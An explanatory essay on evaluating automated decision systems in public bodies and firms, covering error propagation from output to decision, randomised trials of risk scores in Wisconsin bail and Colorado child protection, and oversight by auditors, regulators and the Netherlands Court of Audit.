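# Assessing automated decision systems together with the organisations that use them: evaluation, appeals, error correction and staffing

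## What it means to assess a decision system together with its organisation

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or medical cover. A decision system is software that produces a score, flag, recommendation or decision about a person. Some decision systems apply rules that people wrote, and others apply patterns that a machine-learning program found in past cases. The operating organisation is the public body or company that uses the system. A separate firm, the vendor, often builds the system.

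Assessing a decision system together with its organisation means examining the whole decision process: the software, the staff who enter data and check results, the procedures they follow, the records they keep and the routes by which people can object. The assessor asks how often the software errs, how many people receive a wrong decision, how long they live with it and whether anyone corrects it. This idea has a much longer history in the study of public administration than in computer science.

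### Output, decision and consequence

An output is what the decision system produces in one case, before anyone acts on it, such as a risk score of 7 or the line "refuse, income above the limit". The decision is what the operating organisation then does, such as refusing the claim. The consequence is what happens to the person as a result, such as missing a rent payment. An error can enter at any of these points. A caseworker can refuse a claim that the software had correctly marked for payment, and a claimant who wins her appeal after eight months may already have lost her flat.

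Under full automation, the output takes effect as the decision without any member of staff looking at the case, whereas under decision support a member of staff decides with the output in view. A product's label does not reliably show which of the two an organisation is using. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that developers build and advertise many predictive tools without making clear whether the tools should replace human decision-makers or help them. He also describes vendors repeatedly selling tools on the promise of full automation and then, once errors appear, pointing to fine print requiring that a human always make the final decision.

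Where staff do make the decision, they often don't use the system's output. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites a 2022 review of decision support in clinics, which found that practitioners used it, on average, on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. When their own decision departed from the score, they explained the difference partly by saying that the algorithm overemphasised historical data. The transcripts show how staff reason with a score, but not whether families fared better as a result. Staff can also err in the opposite direction through automation bias, the tendency to follow an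 output, or to miss a problem it did not flag, despite contrary information.

### One claim, from intake to repair

A fictional benefits office illustrates the sequence. The office handles 100,000 claims a year, and its decision system produces a wrong output in 5,000 of them. An output is wrong if it differs from what the benefit rules require on the true facts of the claim. A real office would have to estimate the number of wrong outputs. One of the 5,000 claims concerns a hotel cleaner, also fictional, whose employer pays her every four weeks.

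1. At intake, the cleaner fills in an online form and her employer reports her wages to the tax authority. An intake clerk matches the two records and keys in whatever the form left blank.
2. The decision system produces its output. The rules call for average monthly earnings, but the vendor's software adds up all wages that arrive in the calendar month. Someone on a four-week cycle has thirteen paydays a year, so one month contains two. The cleaner has applied in that month. The software counts double her usual pay, and the output is "refuse, income above the limit".
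3. A caseworker carries out the review, meaning that she checks the output before or soon after it takes effect. She could override it, that is, decide differently. To do so she would have to notice the two payments, have time to look into them and have the authority to disagree. She confirms the refusal, and the output has become a decision.
4. A correspondence clerk sends the letter. The template has a field for the reason and a field for the appeal deadline, but none for the wage figures, so the cleaner cannot see the double count.
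5. The cleaner appeals: she asks for reconsideration and encloses her payslips. An appeals officer who had no part in the refusal reverses it and pays the arrears. Had he upheld it, she could have gone to an outside tribunal.
6. Somebody now has to ask why it happened. The appeals officer reports the double count to the policy team, the vendor changes the calculation, and an analyst searches the year's claims for other people on four-week pay whom the office refused in a two-payday month. Caseworkers reopen those claims.

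The last step is cross-case correction, which means finding the cause of an error and repairing every decision it affected, including those nobody appealed. An office that stops after the fifth step corrects the cleaner's refusal but leaves everyone else on her pay cycle with the same wrong refusal, even though its appeal file would look like a success.

In practice, these steps can overlap, because the people at step three may also have produced the data at step one. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year ethnography of one agency, caseworkers had to collect information about families, feed it to the algorithms, and then take on extra repair work. Front-line staff sometimes also alter the inputs deliberately. Narayanan cites 2017 research on officials who did this because they thought the decision system's result would otherwise be unjust. An evaluator who tested only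 the software would take those inputs as given.

### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists made the underlying point half a century before computer scientists took it up. Lipsky (1969), in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, introduced the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with the public, such as police officers, teachers and judges. Lipsky's later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, explains that these officials must decide each case individually, but huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and thin resources make that impossible, so they fall back on routines. They also have discretion, and the way they use it becomes the policy that the public experiences. If police officers never ticket drivers who are slightly over the speed limit, the effective limit is higher than the posted one. Understanding how a welfare programme treats people therefore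 requires studying how front-line staff apply the law as well as the law itself.

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street–Level Algorithms* that when software takes over part of that front-line job, the timing of adjustments changes. An official who meets a case that the rule did not foresee can think about what the rule is for and adjust her reading of it before she decides. A trained classifier applies the boundary it already has, possibly with high confidence, and at best changes afterwards, once it has received feedback or new training data. Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed breastfeeding photographs, and its moderation team then had to settle cases nobody had planned for, such as whether a photograph counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not eating or the child was much older. The team debated such questions and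 worked out where to draw the line. A classifier that meets an unfamiliar photograph removes it or leaves it up according to its training. Alkhatib and Bernstein therefore borrow two remedies from bureaucracies, audits and recourse for the affected person.

The contrast somewhat overstates the advantage that Alkhatib and Bernstein see in people, which exists only where the organisation lets people use it. Narayanan gives the example of a Facebook moderator who saw a photograph of a white family with a Black child above a caption about a home needing a pet. She could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no written rule covered an insult made by picture and caption together. She understood the case, but her employer had not given her the discretion to act on it.

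The other half of the contrast may also be becoming outdated. It fits fixed rules and trained classifiers better than large language models, which can at least process the text of a policy and the facts of a new case together before producing an answer. In August 2025 Narayanan still thought that software was not close to doing the whole front-line job, which includes explaining decisions, adapting policy to new situations or passing them to a human, and handling some appeals. One of his reasons was that a language model may not understand a policy as well as its fluent answers suggest. The field moves fast and his judgement is more than a year old, so it may no longer hold. But even the software he imagines would pass some cases to people, and an organisation would have to employ them.

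A second line of argument began in computer science, among researchers trying to make machine-learning systems fair. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that most of this work falls into what they call the framing trap, which means modelling only part of the system across which a social standard, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. They distinguish three frames. Within the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks how well the model's outputs match the labels in the data. Within the data frame, the researcher also questions the inputs and outputs themselves, and can check the training data for bias or impose a mathematical fairness condition. Only the sociotechnical frame includes the people and institutions that act on the output.

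The paper's main example is the risk score that a judge sees when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The model predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear in court, while the judge decides whether to release them, set bail or detain them. A vendor may guarantee that, at given thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage, but the guarantee holds only if judges follow the score. In a hypothetical case, a tool flags 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants, so its outputs show no gap. Judges detain every flagged Black defendant and half of the flagged white defendants, and release everyone else. As a result, 300 Black defendants and 150 white defendants are in jail, even though the tool passed a test of its outputs.

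According to a 2018 study that Narayanan quotes, the introduction of risk assessment in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, although the scores were no more racially biased than judges' discretion had been. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Testing the scoring tool alone could not have revealed this disparity, because it came from differences in how judges changed their practice.

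Selbst and colleagues name four further traps: moving a tool to a setting it was not designed for (portability), treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness (formalism), overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it (ripple effect), and never asking whether the best remedy involves technology (solutionism).

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who spent years in the field of algorithmic fairness, argues that we should assess and design the "algorithmic bureaucracy", a term he takes from earlier work. He uses "bureaucracy" neutrally, for any hierarchy, public or private, in which senior people make policy and front-line staff apply it. He considers it effectively a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair in terms of its statistical properties, because those properties are only weakly related to what happens to people.

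A bureaucracy has to set goals, make policies and decide individual cases, and software changes all three. Officials in a traditional bureaucracy rarely state their goals in the abstract; they discover what they value by choosing between concrete policies. A machine-learning model needs an explicit objective, and if officials don't set one, developers may choose whatever is technically convenient. The policy is then encoded in a model or in coded rules, and some mixture of people and software decides individual cases. Narayanan finds many of the worst failures in these individual cases. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often on flawed data and with no opportunity to appeal. He argues that campaigners have found it easier to get a statistical disparity fixed than to get an appeals process, partly because appeals need staff, and saving on staff was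 a major reason to automate.

### The case for a narrow test

A technical test of the decision system alone has clear advantages over a study of the whole process. Once an evaluator has a file of old cases with known answers, she can run the software on it with little effort, repeat the run after every update and test a rival product on the same cases. The results are comparable because the test leaves out the organisation. A study of the whole process needs access to caseworkers, letters and appeal records, and its findings may hold for only one office.

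Narrow tests of the software alone can also find faults. Narayanan describes how journalists in 2021 tested Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from video. The same video scored much higher when a bookshelf was digitally added to the background, or glasses to the candidate's face. This flaw can be found without studying how employers use the tool. As of August 2025, he knew of no vendor of such hiring products that had allowed an independent audit of whether they work, as opposed to whether they are biased, so even narrow tests are overdue in that market. He also grants that the narrow approach has let researchers be rigorous and make progress without first settling political disputes.

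A wide boundary can make assessment unmanageable. A benefits decision depends on the caseworker, her manager's targets, the agency's budget, the legislature and the local job market, and an assessor who had to model all of these would never finish. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that including every person and thing that touches the tool would lose the benefits of abstraction, the simplification that makes a problem tractable. They propose drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, and stating which parts of the system the evaluation covers.

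De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) give that advice more structure in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They point out that organisations need simplification too, since each department needs only part of the picture to do its job, but that leaving out something critical is dangerous. To find such gaps, they look in turn at the algorithm, the staff who operate it, the organisation that manages them, and the laws and norms above it. They applied this scheme to a tender in which the Dutch public employment service, UWV, sought a system to match jobseekers with work by their skills. The documents set no performance measure or minimum standard, and specified no way for a jobseeker to complain about the system. UWV may well have a general complaints procedure, and the system did not yet exist, so this is evidence about planning, not about harm. Still, UWV omitted both the narrow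 test of performance and the appeal route, which makes it hard to argue that attention to one displaced the other.

"Category error" is therefore too strong if it means that the software's error rate does not matter, because nobody can work out how a decision process affects people without knowing that rate. For the invented benefits office, the assessment can reasonably cover everything from the arrival of the data to the repair of every decision affected by an error. The assessor should state that it excludes the generosity of the benefit and employers' payroll habits. The vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, but if caseworkers confirmed all 100,000 outputs a year, the office would issue 5,000 wrong decisions. Caseworkers lower that number when they correct a wrong output and raise it when they mistakenly change one of the 95,000 correct ones.

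## How the combined work of people and software is measured

The effect of a decision system is the difference between what happens to people when an organisation uses it and what would have happened to them otherwise. A vendor's accuracy figure measures neither. If caseworkers in the invented benefits office confirm every output of software that is 95% accurate, they will get 5,000 of the year's 100,000 claims wrong. That is an improvement if they would get 8,000 wrong without the software, but it makes things worse if they would get only 3,000 wrong.

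Staff follow some outputs and not others, so the effect also depends on which decisions the software changes. A mediocre tool that catches the mistakes caseworkers tend to make can help more than a very accurate one that is right only about claims they already decide correctly. Assessors also can't assume that good software and competent staff will do better together than apart. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, beat the better of the two working alone.

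Some of the early evidence concerns the pretrial risk scores that American judges see. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found virtually no evidence on how the scores affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities, although both supporters and critics were making confident claims. In a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects depend on how judges use the tools. Stevenson's Kentucky study, which Narayanan quotes, found a racial gap in the gains statewide but little gap within any one county.

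Two invented counties show how both findings can be true. In a rural county with 900 white and 100 Black defendants, judges who start to see risk scores raise the release rate by 10 percentage points for both groups. In a city with 500 white and 500 Black defendants, judges raise it by 2 points for both. Across the two counties, judges release 100 more white defendants out of 1,400, a rise of 7.1 points, but only 20 more Black defendants out of 600, a rise of 3.3 points. An evaluator would find equal treatment within each county but a widening gap across the state. In the real Kentucky study, judges were not randomly assigned to see scores, so other changes in the rural counties at the same time could account for part of the difference.

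### Outputs, decisions, consequences and burdens

An assessor can measure a decision process at four points. The software's outputs are the easiest to measure, because the assessor needs only old cases with known answers. The next point is the decisions staff make, where the measures are how many claims the office refuses, how often caseworkers agree with the software, and how long they take. The operating organisation usually has these figures already. They show whether the software changes what staff do, but not whether the change is an improvement.

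Consequences are harder to measure because someone else often holds the evidence. KyPolicy's *Disparate Justice*, a report on pretrial release in Kentucky's counties, lists job loss and a higher likelihood of being found guilty and of later crime among the risks of being jailed before trial. A court file may record the detention but not that the defendant lost his job. An evaluator who wants to count lost jobs needs employment records or interviews, and permission to link them to the court's data.

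The fourth point is the burden that the process puts on people, regardless of what it decides. Narayanan describes hiring tools that make applicants answer set questions to a camera, or play a game that tests how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. He argues that such a tool demeans applicants even if it produces no racial or gender gap. Employers use these tools mainly for retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them, so the burden falls on people with lower incomes. A bias audit of one product cannot detect this disparity, because the people who escape the burden never take the test.

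Burdens can still be measured. The invented office could record how many documents it asks for, how many times people have to call, and how many days they wait for money. A table of these burdens would show that the hotel cleaner whose refusal the appeals officer reversed had to find her payslips, write an appeal and go without the benefit until the arrears came, while a table of final decisions would just count her case as a success.

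### The missing-outcome problem

Judging decisions by their consequences runs into the selective labels problem. If a judge releases one defendant and detains another, the court will find out whether the first is arrested again, but not what the second would have done if released. Nobody can therefore check whether detaining him was necessary. The same problem arises when a bank turns down a borrower who might have repaid, or an employer rejects an applicant who might have done the job well.

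Evaluators can use released defendants to estimate how detained defendants with similar files would have behaved only if the judge did not react to something outside the file, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom. If judges detain the people who seem more dangerous in such unrecorded ways, the released defendants will be less dangerous than detained ones with similar files, and the comparison will make detention look less necessary than it was.

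The gap also makes it harder for judges to learn. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, people get better at assessing their own decisions and an AI's input when someone tells them the correct answer after each case. A judge can get such feedback only on defendants she released.

Benefit claims are easier in this respect. An auditor with the hotel cleaner's payslips can establish after the refusal whether her income was below the limit, so the office only has to pay someone to re-examine refused claims. But the problem returns if the office uses a score to choose whom to investigate for fraud. It then learns little about the people it doesn't investigate, so it cannot tell how much fraud the score misses unless it also investigates some people at random.

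### How randomisation gets round part of the problem

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial to measure whether a software recommendation leads to fewer needless restrictions on defendants. A judge decides every case, and in some cases, chosen at random, also sees the software's recommendation. Because the random selection is by case, the same judge can work both with and without the software.

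Chance alone decides which cases come with a recommendation, so the two groups of defendants are alike except for random variation, including in the share who would offend if released. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's results from the other's. The following figures are invented and, for simplicity, the judge either releases or detains each defendant.

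| Per 1,000 defendants | Without recommendation | With recommendation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 280 | −20 |
| Released and offended | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| Released and did not offend | 600 | 615 | +15 |
| Needlessly detained | unknown | unknown | −15 |

The first three rows are visible to the court. The last row, which counts people within the first, follows from them in three steps.

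1. The defendants who would not offend if released consist of those whom the judge released and who did not offend, plus those whom the judge needlessly detained.
2. Randomisation makes this total the same in both groups. So 600 plus the needless detentions without a recommendation equals 615 plus the needless detentions with one.
3. The number of needless detentions must therefore be 15 lower with a recommendation.

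Every defendant falls into one of the first three rows, so those three changes add up to zero. The fall of 15 therefore equals the change in detentions plus the change in released people who offend. In percentage points, detentions fall by 2 and offences after release rise by 0.5, so needless detentions fall by 1.5. This calculation works only if detentions and offences are both measured as shares of all defendants. An evaluator who instead used the offending rate among released defendants, which rises from 14.3% to 14.6%, would get the wrong answer.

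The trial measures how much the software's recommendations change the number of errors, but not the total number of errors. Of the 300 people detained without a recommendation, 50 might have stayed out of trouble if released, or 250, and the observed results would be the same. The change is usually what matters when deciding whether to adopt the software, but a campaigner can't use this design to find out how many people a court jails needlessly.

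The invented recommendation leads to 5 more offences and 15 fewer needless detentions per 1,000 defendants, or 10 fewer wrong decisions in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who considers one such offence worse than three needless detentions should still reject the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues contrast this analysis with an ordinary A/B test, which compares the two groups' decisions or their outcomes. Such a test would measure the fall in detentions and the rise in offences, but would not combine them to count each kind of mistake.

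The derivation depends on two assumptions besides the lottery. The first is that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing could directly change their behaviour. The second is that a recommendation in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. The second is less likely to hold, because a judge who has read hundreds of recommendations may start to reason the same way in cases without one. The researchers limited their analysis to first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

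### What the trial in Wisconsin found

The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and used a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date, of new crime and of new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines the scores with some local considerations to produce a recommendation. The judge could require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Needless cash bail is therefore the mistake that corresponds to needless detention. The two differ because some defendants pay cash bail and go free, while others stay in jail on a signature bond because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

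In a preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give figures for 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see the recommendation and in 75.5% when the judge did. But the share of defendants who had to post cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. The judge imposed it more often when the formula recommended it and less often when the formula did not, and these shifts nearly cancelled out. The share of wrong decisions did not change by a statistically detectable amount, whichever of the three risks the researchers used to define a wrong decision.

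The trial had no group in which the formula decided alone, but the researchers could still put limits on what its results would have been. They knew what the formula recommended in every case, and how the defendants whom the judge released on a signature bond had behaved. For the other defendants, they worked out the best and worst results that the data allowed. The resulting range was narrow enough to conclude that the formula alone would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. If a needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date, the judge is preferable to the formula. When the comparison is with a new violent offence, the judge is preferable even if a needless cash bail counts only 0.35 times as much. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the evidence did not favour the formula at any of them.

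The same method works for any software that can produce a recommendation from the old files. The researchers tried Llama 3, an openly available language model, and it too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. Llama 3 is old by late-2026 standards, so this is weak evidence about current models, but a court could repeat the test with a newer one without running another trial. The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule was to show it only for defendants with many risk factors, and even this would have cut wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

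There are several reasons not to generalise from this result to risk scores as a whole. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. Economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, who ran their own trial in child protection, point out that an earlier analysis of the same experiment evaluated a single judge. The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. Cash bail counts as correct if the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if he would have paid the cash bail and offended anyway. The measure leaves out the effects of detention on a person's job or later life.

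### A trial in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) could follow consequences further because they had hospital records for all of Colorado. In one large county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports of child abuse and neglect. They investigate roughly 30% of the reports. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in a randomly chosen set of households, but no scores for children in the other households. The trial covered 4,681 children. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, so the trial could compare having the scores throughout with never having them.

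The score predicts whether the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 records of past reports. Given one child whom the agency later placed in foster care and one whom it did not, the tool gives the first a higher score about 76% of the time. It relies mainly on the family's history with the agency and does not use the new allegation, which the workers hear read aloud. The workers were free to ignore the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

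Grimon and Mills combined six hospital measures, including urgent admissions, injuries and drug-related visits, into an index of harm. With the tool, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children among the worst 1% fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, and injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 to 0.13 per child. These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The injury result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not the index or the test on the worst 1%.

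The agency investigated no more families with the tool than without it, and the teams investigated high-scoring children no more often. An evaluator who judged the tool by how closely decisions followed its scores would have wrongly concluded that it had no effect. By the same measure, she would have wrongly concluded that the software in Dane County improved decisions, since the judge there agreed with it more often but decided no better.

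To find out what had changed, Grimon and Mills looked at the children whom the teams decided not to investigate. The lottery had given both groups the same mix of children at the start, so if the uninvestigated children later came to less harm in the group with scores, the teams must have become better at recognising which families were safe to leave alone. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, though the difference was only marginally significant. With the tool, investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it.

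The teams' notes suggest an explanation. With the tool, workers wrote more often about siblings, custody and how the new report differed from the family's past. The score may have saved them from piecing together an old file and left more time for the current allegation. The largest gains came in complicated cases, which fits this explanation. But the trial cannot rule out that seeing a score simply reminded workers to think about family history, in which case a much cruder tool might have worked as well.

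Its evidence on fairness is thinner. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children far more often than others, and this gap largely disappeared among teams with the tool. But only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared may contain as few as 23. Gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others shrank by 50 to 80%, but the researchers cannot distinguish these reductions from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant result, which the researchers attribute in the February 2026 version to misusing a statistical command.

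Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Workers using the tool did slightly better than this automatic rule, even under assumptions that favour the algorithm, unless investigations have an implausibly large effect. The difference is within the margin of error. Automatic selection would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children, and an investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family even when it ends with no finding.

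### Longer periods and other offices

The hospital records in the Colorado trial end in June 2022, three months after the last family entered the lottery. The county then made the tool available for all families, so there is no comparison group to show how its effects change in later years. After five years, workers might rely on the score too much, or they might learn where it goes wrong and use it better. The benefits were similar for children who entered in the first three quarters of the trial and absent for those who entered in the last, probably because they were observed for so little time. The researchers found no sign that the tool had drawn attention away from families without scores, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule this out.

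The result also may not hold elsewhere. The county's population is 92% white, and the agency investigates a smaller share of reports than the national average of about 50%. Teams there must decide unanimously, and they received training on what the score leaves out. Grimon and Mills suspect that group discussion and the workers' knowledge of the allegation, which the tool lacked, were important. However, their trial had no comparison group of workers deciding alone. The two trials therefore do not show that scores suit child protection and not bail. The Wisconsin judge decided alone and received an explicit recommendation, and the researchers there measured court dates and arrests rather than injuries. Any of these differences could explain why one tool helped and the other did not. Unlike the trials, Stevenson's study covers many counties and judges, but it did not use random assignment.

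To learn what effect its own software has, an organisation will usually have to measure it, ideally in a pilot. Amsterdam did this with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The invented benefits office could hide the software's output from caseworkers in a random tenth of claims. Auditors would then re-examine a sample of claims decided with and without the output, including both awards and refusals, and the office would compare error rates, waiting times and requests for documents between the two groups.

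The office would have to choose whether to randomise claims or whole teams. If it randomises claims, each caseworker handles some with a software output and some without, and habits she picks up from the software may carry over to the claims without one. Randomising teams reduces this carry-over, but a few unusually good or bad teams can distort the result, so the trial has to be larger. A claimant who applies twice should stay in the same group, as the Colorado households did, or many people will end up with a mixture of both treatments. The auditors should not know which claims came with an output, in case they look harder for mistakes in one group.

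## Who evaluates, what they may see and what follows

The hypothetical benefits office could run its pilot with its own staff, hire a firm to run it, or skip the pilot and wait for a state auditor to ask questions. The choice affects what the evaluator can find out. It also affects what happens to a bad result, because whoever pays for an evaluation can often decide who reads it.

People evaluating the whole decision process need case files as well as the software's code, so that they can work out what the right decisions would have been. They also need records of overrides and appeals to see which errors staff and claimants caught. Caseworkers can tell them about workarounds that nobody wrote down. The table gives the usual position of seven kinds of evaluator, although contracts and national laws differ a lot.

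| Evaluator | Who pays | What they usually see | When they look | Can a bad finding stop the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor | Code and test data; customers' case files and appeals only if the contract allows | Before sale and at updates | Yes, if the vendor accepts the lost sales |
| The organisation's own team | The operating organisation | Case files, overrides, appeals and staff; often not a vendor's code | At any time, including before launch | Yes, if managers agree |
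| Hired auditor | Usually the organisation or vendor under audit | Whatever the client hands over | Once, or once a year | Only if the client acts or a law forces it to |
| National audit office | Taxpayers | Models, documents and staff, under legal powers | Usually after launch, and rarely twice | No, it reports to parliament |
| Regulator | Taxpayers, sometimes through fees | What its statute lets it demand | Often after a complaint or scandal | Often, by order or fine |
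| Outside researchers | Universities, funders or newspapers | Public documents, plus whatever the organisation shares | When they get access | Only through publicity or a later court case |
| Affected people | Themselves, or a charity | Their own letters and files | After a decision; sometimes in a consultation before launch | Rarely, unless a court rules more widely |

### Tests by the vendor and by the organisation itself

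The vendor knows the code and can fix a fault before any claimant encounters it, but it tests the software against its own understanding of the task. In the invented example, the vendor would find that its software correctly adds up each calendar month's wages, as the programmers intended. An analyst at the benefits office is more likely to find the double count because she can see appeals from people paid every four weeks. But she may not be allowed to see the code, and her manager may have promised savings from the system.

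Even an honest evaluator can change the result by choosing how to test. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed, to sort 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She tested eight reasonable setups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. The setups agreed with human coders about equally often, on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions, but for 24.3% of the questions the topic depended on the setup.

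Yorke then kept only the 908 questions on which all eight setups agreed. Their shared answer matched the human coders' topic on 717 of these, or 79.0%. The default setup's accuracy had been 69.6% on the full set, so it rose by more than nine points without any answer changing. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, so a buyer has to ask which cases the vendor left out.

The same problem affects promises that staff will check uncertain cases. Yorke tried a rule that sends an answer to a person if the model's score for it is below 0.99. The rule flagged 36.0% of answers in the default setup but 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the procedure may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. The experiment covers one model and one task, and no decision about anyone's benefits depended on it, but leaving out hard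 cases will raise a system's score on any test.

Yorke also read 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance, the work of establishing whether people can rely on a system. Both sets call for testing and human oversight, but they mostly let organisations choose the measures and the pass mark. The British documents assign more of the checking to the public body that uses the system, while the EU documents assign more to the provider and let it assess its own compliance for many high-risk systems. Neither set creates a general duty to get independent approval for ordinary classification software.

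### Hired auditors in New York

New York City went further and required outside auditors for hiring tools. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) sets out the duties, which have applied since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for a job in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500 for a first violation. The auditor is independent in that it is a separate party, but the employer commissions the audit.

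The audit compares the tool's selection rates across sexes and across racial or ethnic groups. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is half the men's, so their "impact ratio" is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes this figure and keeps using the tool has met the audit requirement. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job, what recruiters do with its ranking, or whether a rejected applicant can get a mistake corrected.

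Few employers seem to publish even that much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. According to *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law covers only tools that play a predominant role in the decision. An employer that says its managers play that role has no audit to publish, and a student can't tell from its website whether the managers really decide.

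The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of its work. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The department therefore missed many potential violations. The count doesn't establish that over half of the companies broke the law, because the violations are only potential and one company can account for more than one.

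The department was as separate from the employers as the Comptroller was, so financial dependence on them can't be the explanation. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and reviewed the bias audits inadequately. The department has committed to adopting most of the 13 recommendations.

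An agency that waits for complaints is badly placed to detect discrimination, because a rejected applicant usually sees only her own result. She would need other people's results to notice that a tool selects women half as often as men.

### The Netherlands Court of Audit

A national audit office doesn't depend on fees from the organisations it examines, and it can ask to see how they run their systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which reports to parliament on how the government spends money and carries out policy, developed a framework for examining algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applied it in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Six of the nine algorithms did not meet the basic requirements.

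*Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), the Court's full report in Dutch, says the auditors chose systems in current use that had a large effect on people or businesses and that they suspected of carrying high risks. Six failures out of nine is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate across government. The auditors scored each system on governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management, and considered ethical questions under all four. A system failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

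All three systems that passed were technically simple. One helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, one matches traffic offences to the addresses of vehicle owners, and one alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking. Three others, for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, failed mainly on IT management. The organisations could not show that only authorised staff could access the data or change the software. The systems used by the police, the migration directorate and the agency for identity data had problems in several areas.

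The identity agency used image-recognition software to judge passport photographs. It had outsourced the software's development and management without clear contract terms, so it could not verify that the software still worked properly. It also did not know which characteristics of a photograph the software used. The auditors could inspect most organisations' models and found that these could be explained in outline, but they could not see which variables this software used. Their right to question the agency was of little use because the agency had never secured the information from its vendor.

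The auditors looked more closely at the pandemic support, interviewing staff and following an application through the process. The decision system approved low-risk applications without human involvement, and the money arrived within five days. Staff examined the rest, including every application that was refused. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it awarded, so nobody could tell whether staff had decided those applications correctly. The auditors pointed out this gap but did not re-examine a sample of applications themselves. Passing their test means that an organisation has controls in place, but its software could still have a high error rate.

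After the audit, the state secretary for digitalisation asked departments to have their own IT and privacy officers judge whether the six systems could responsibly stay in use. The officers thought the risks were sufficiently under control for the time being, and she accepted this. Departments therefore effectively decided for themselves whether to continue, which shows the limit of an audit office's power. Several organisations disputed the findings, and *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) calls the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

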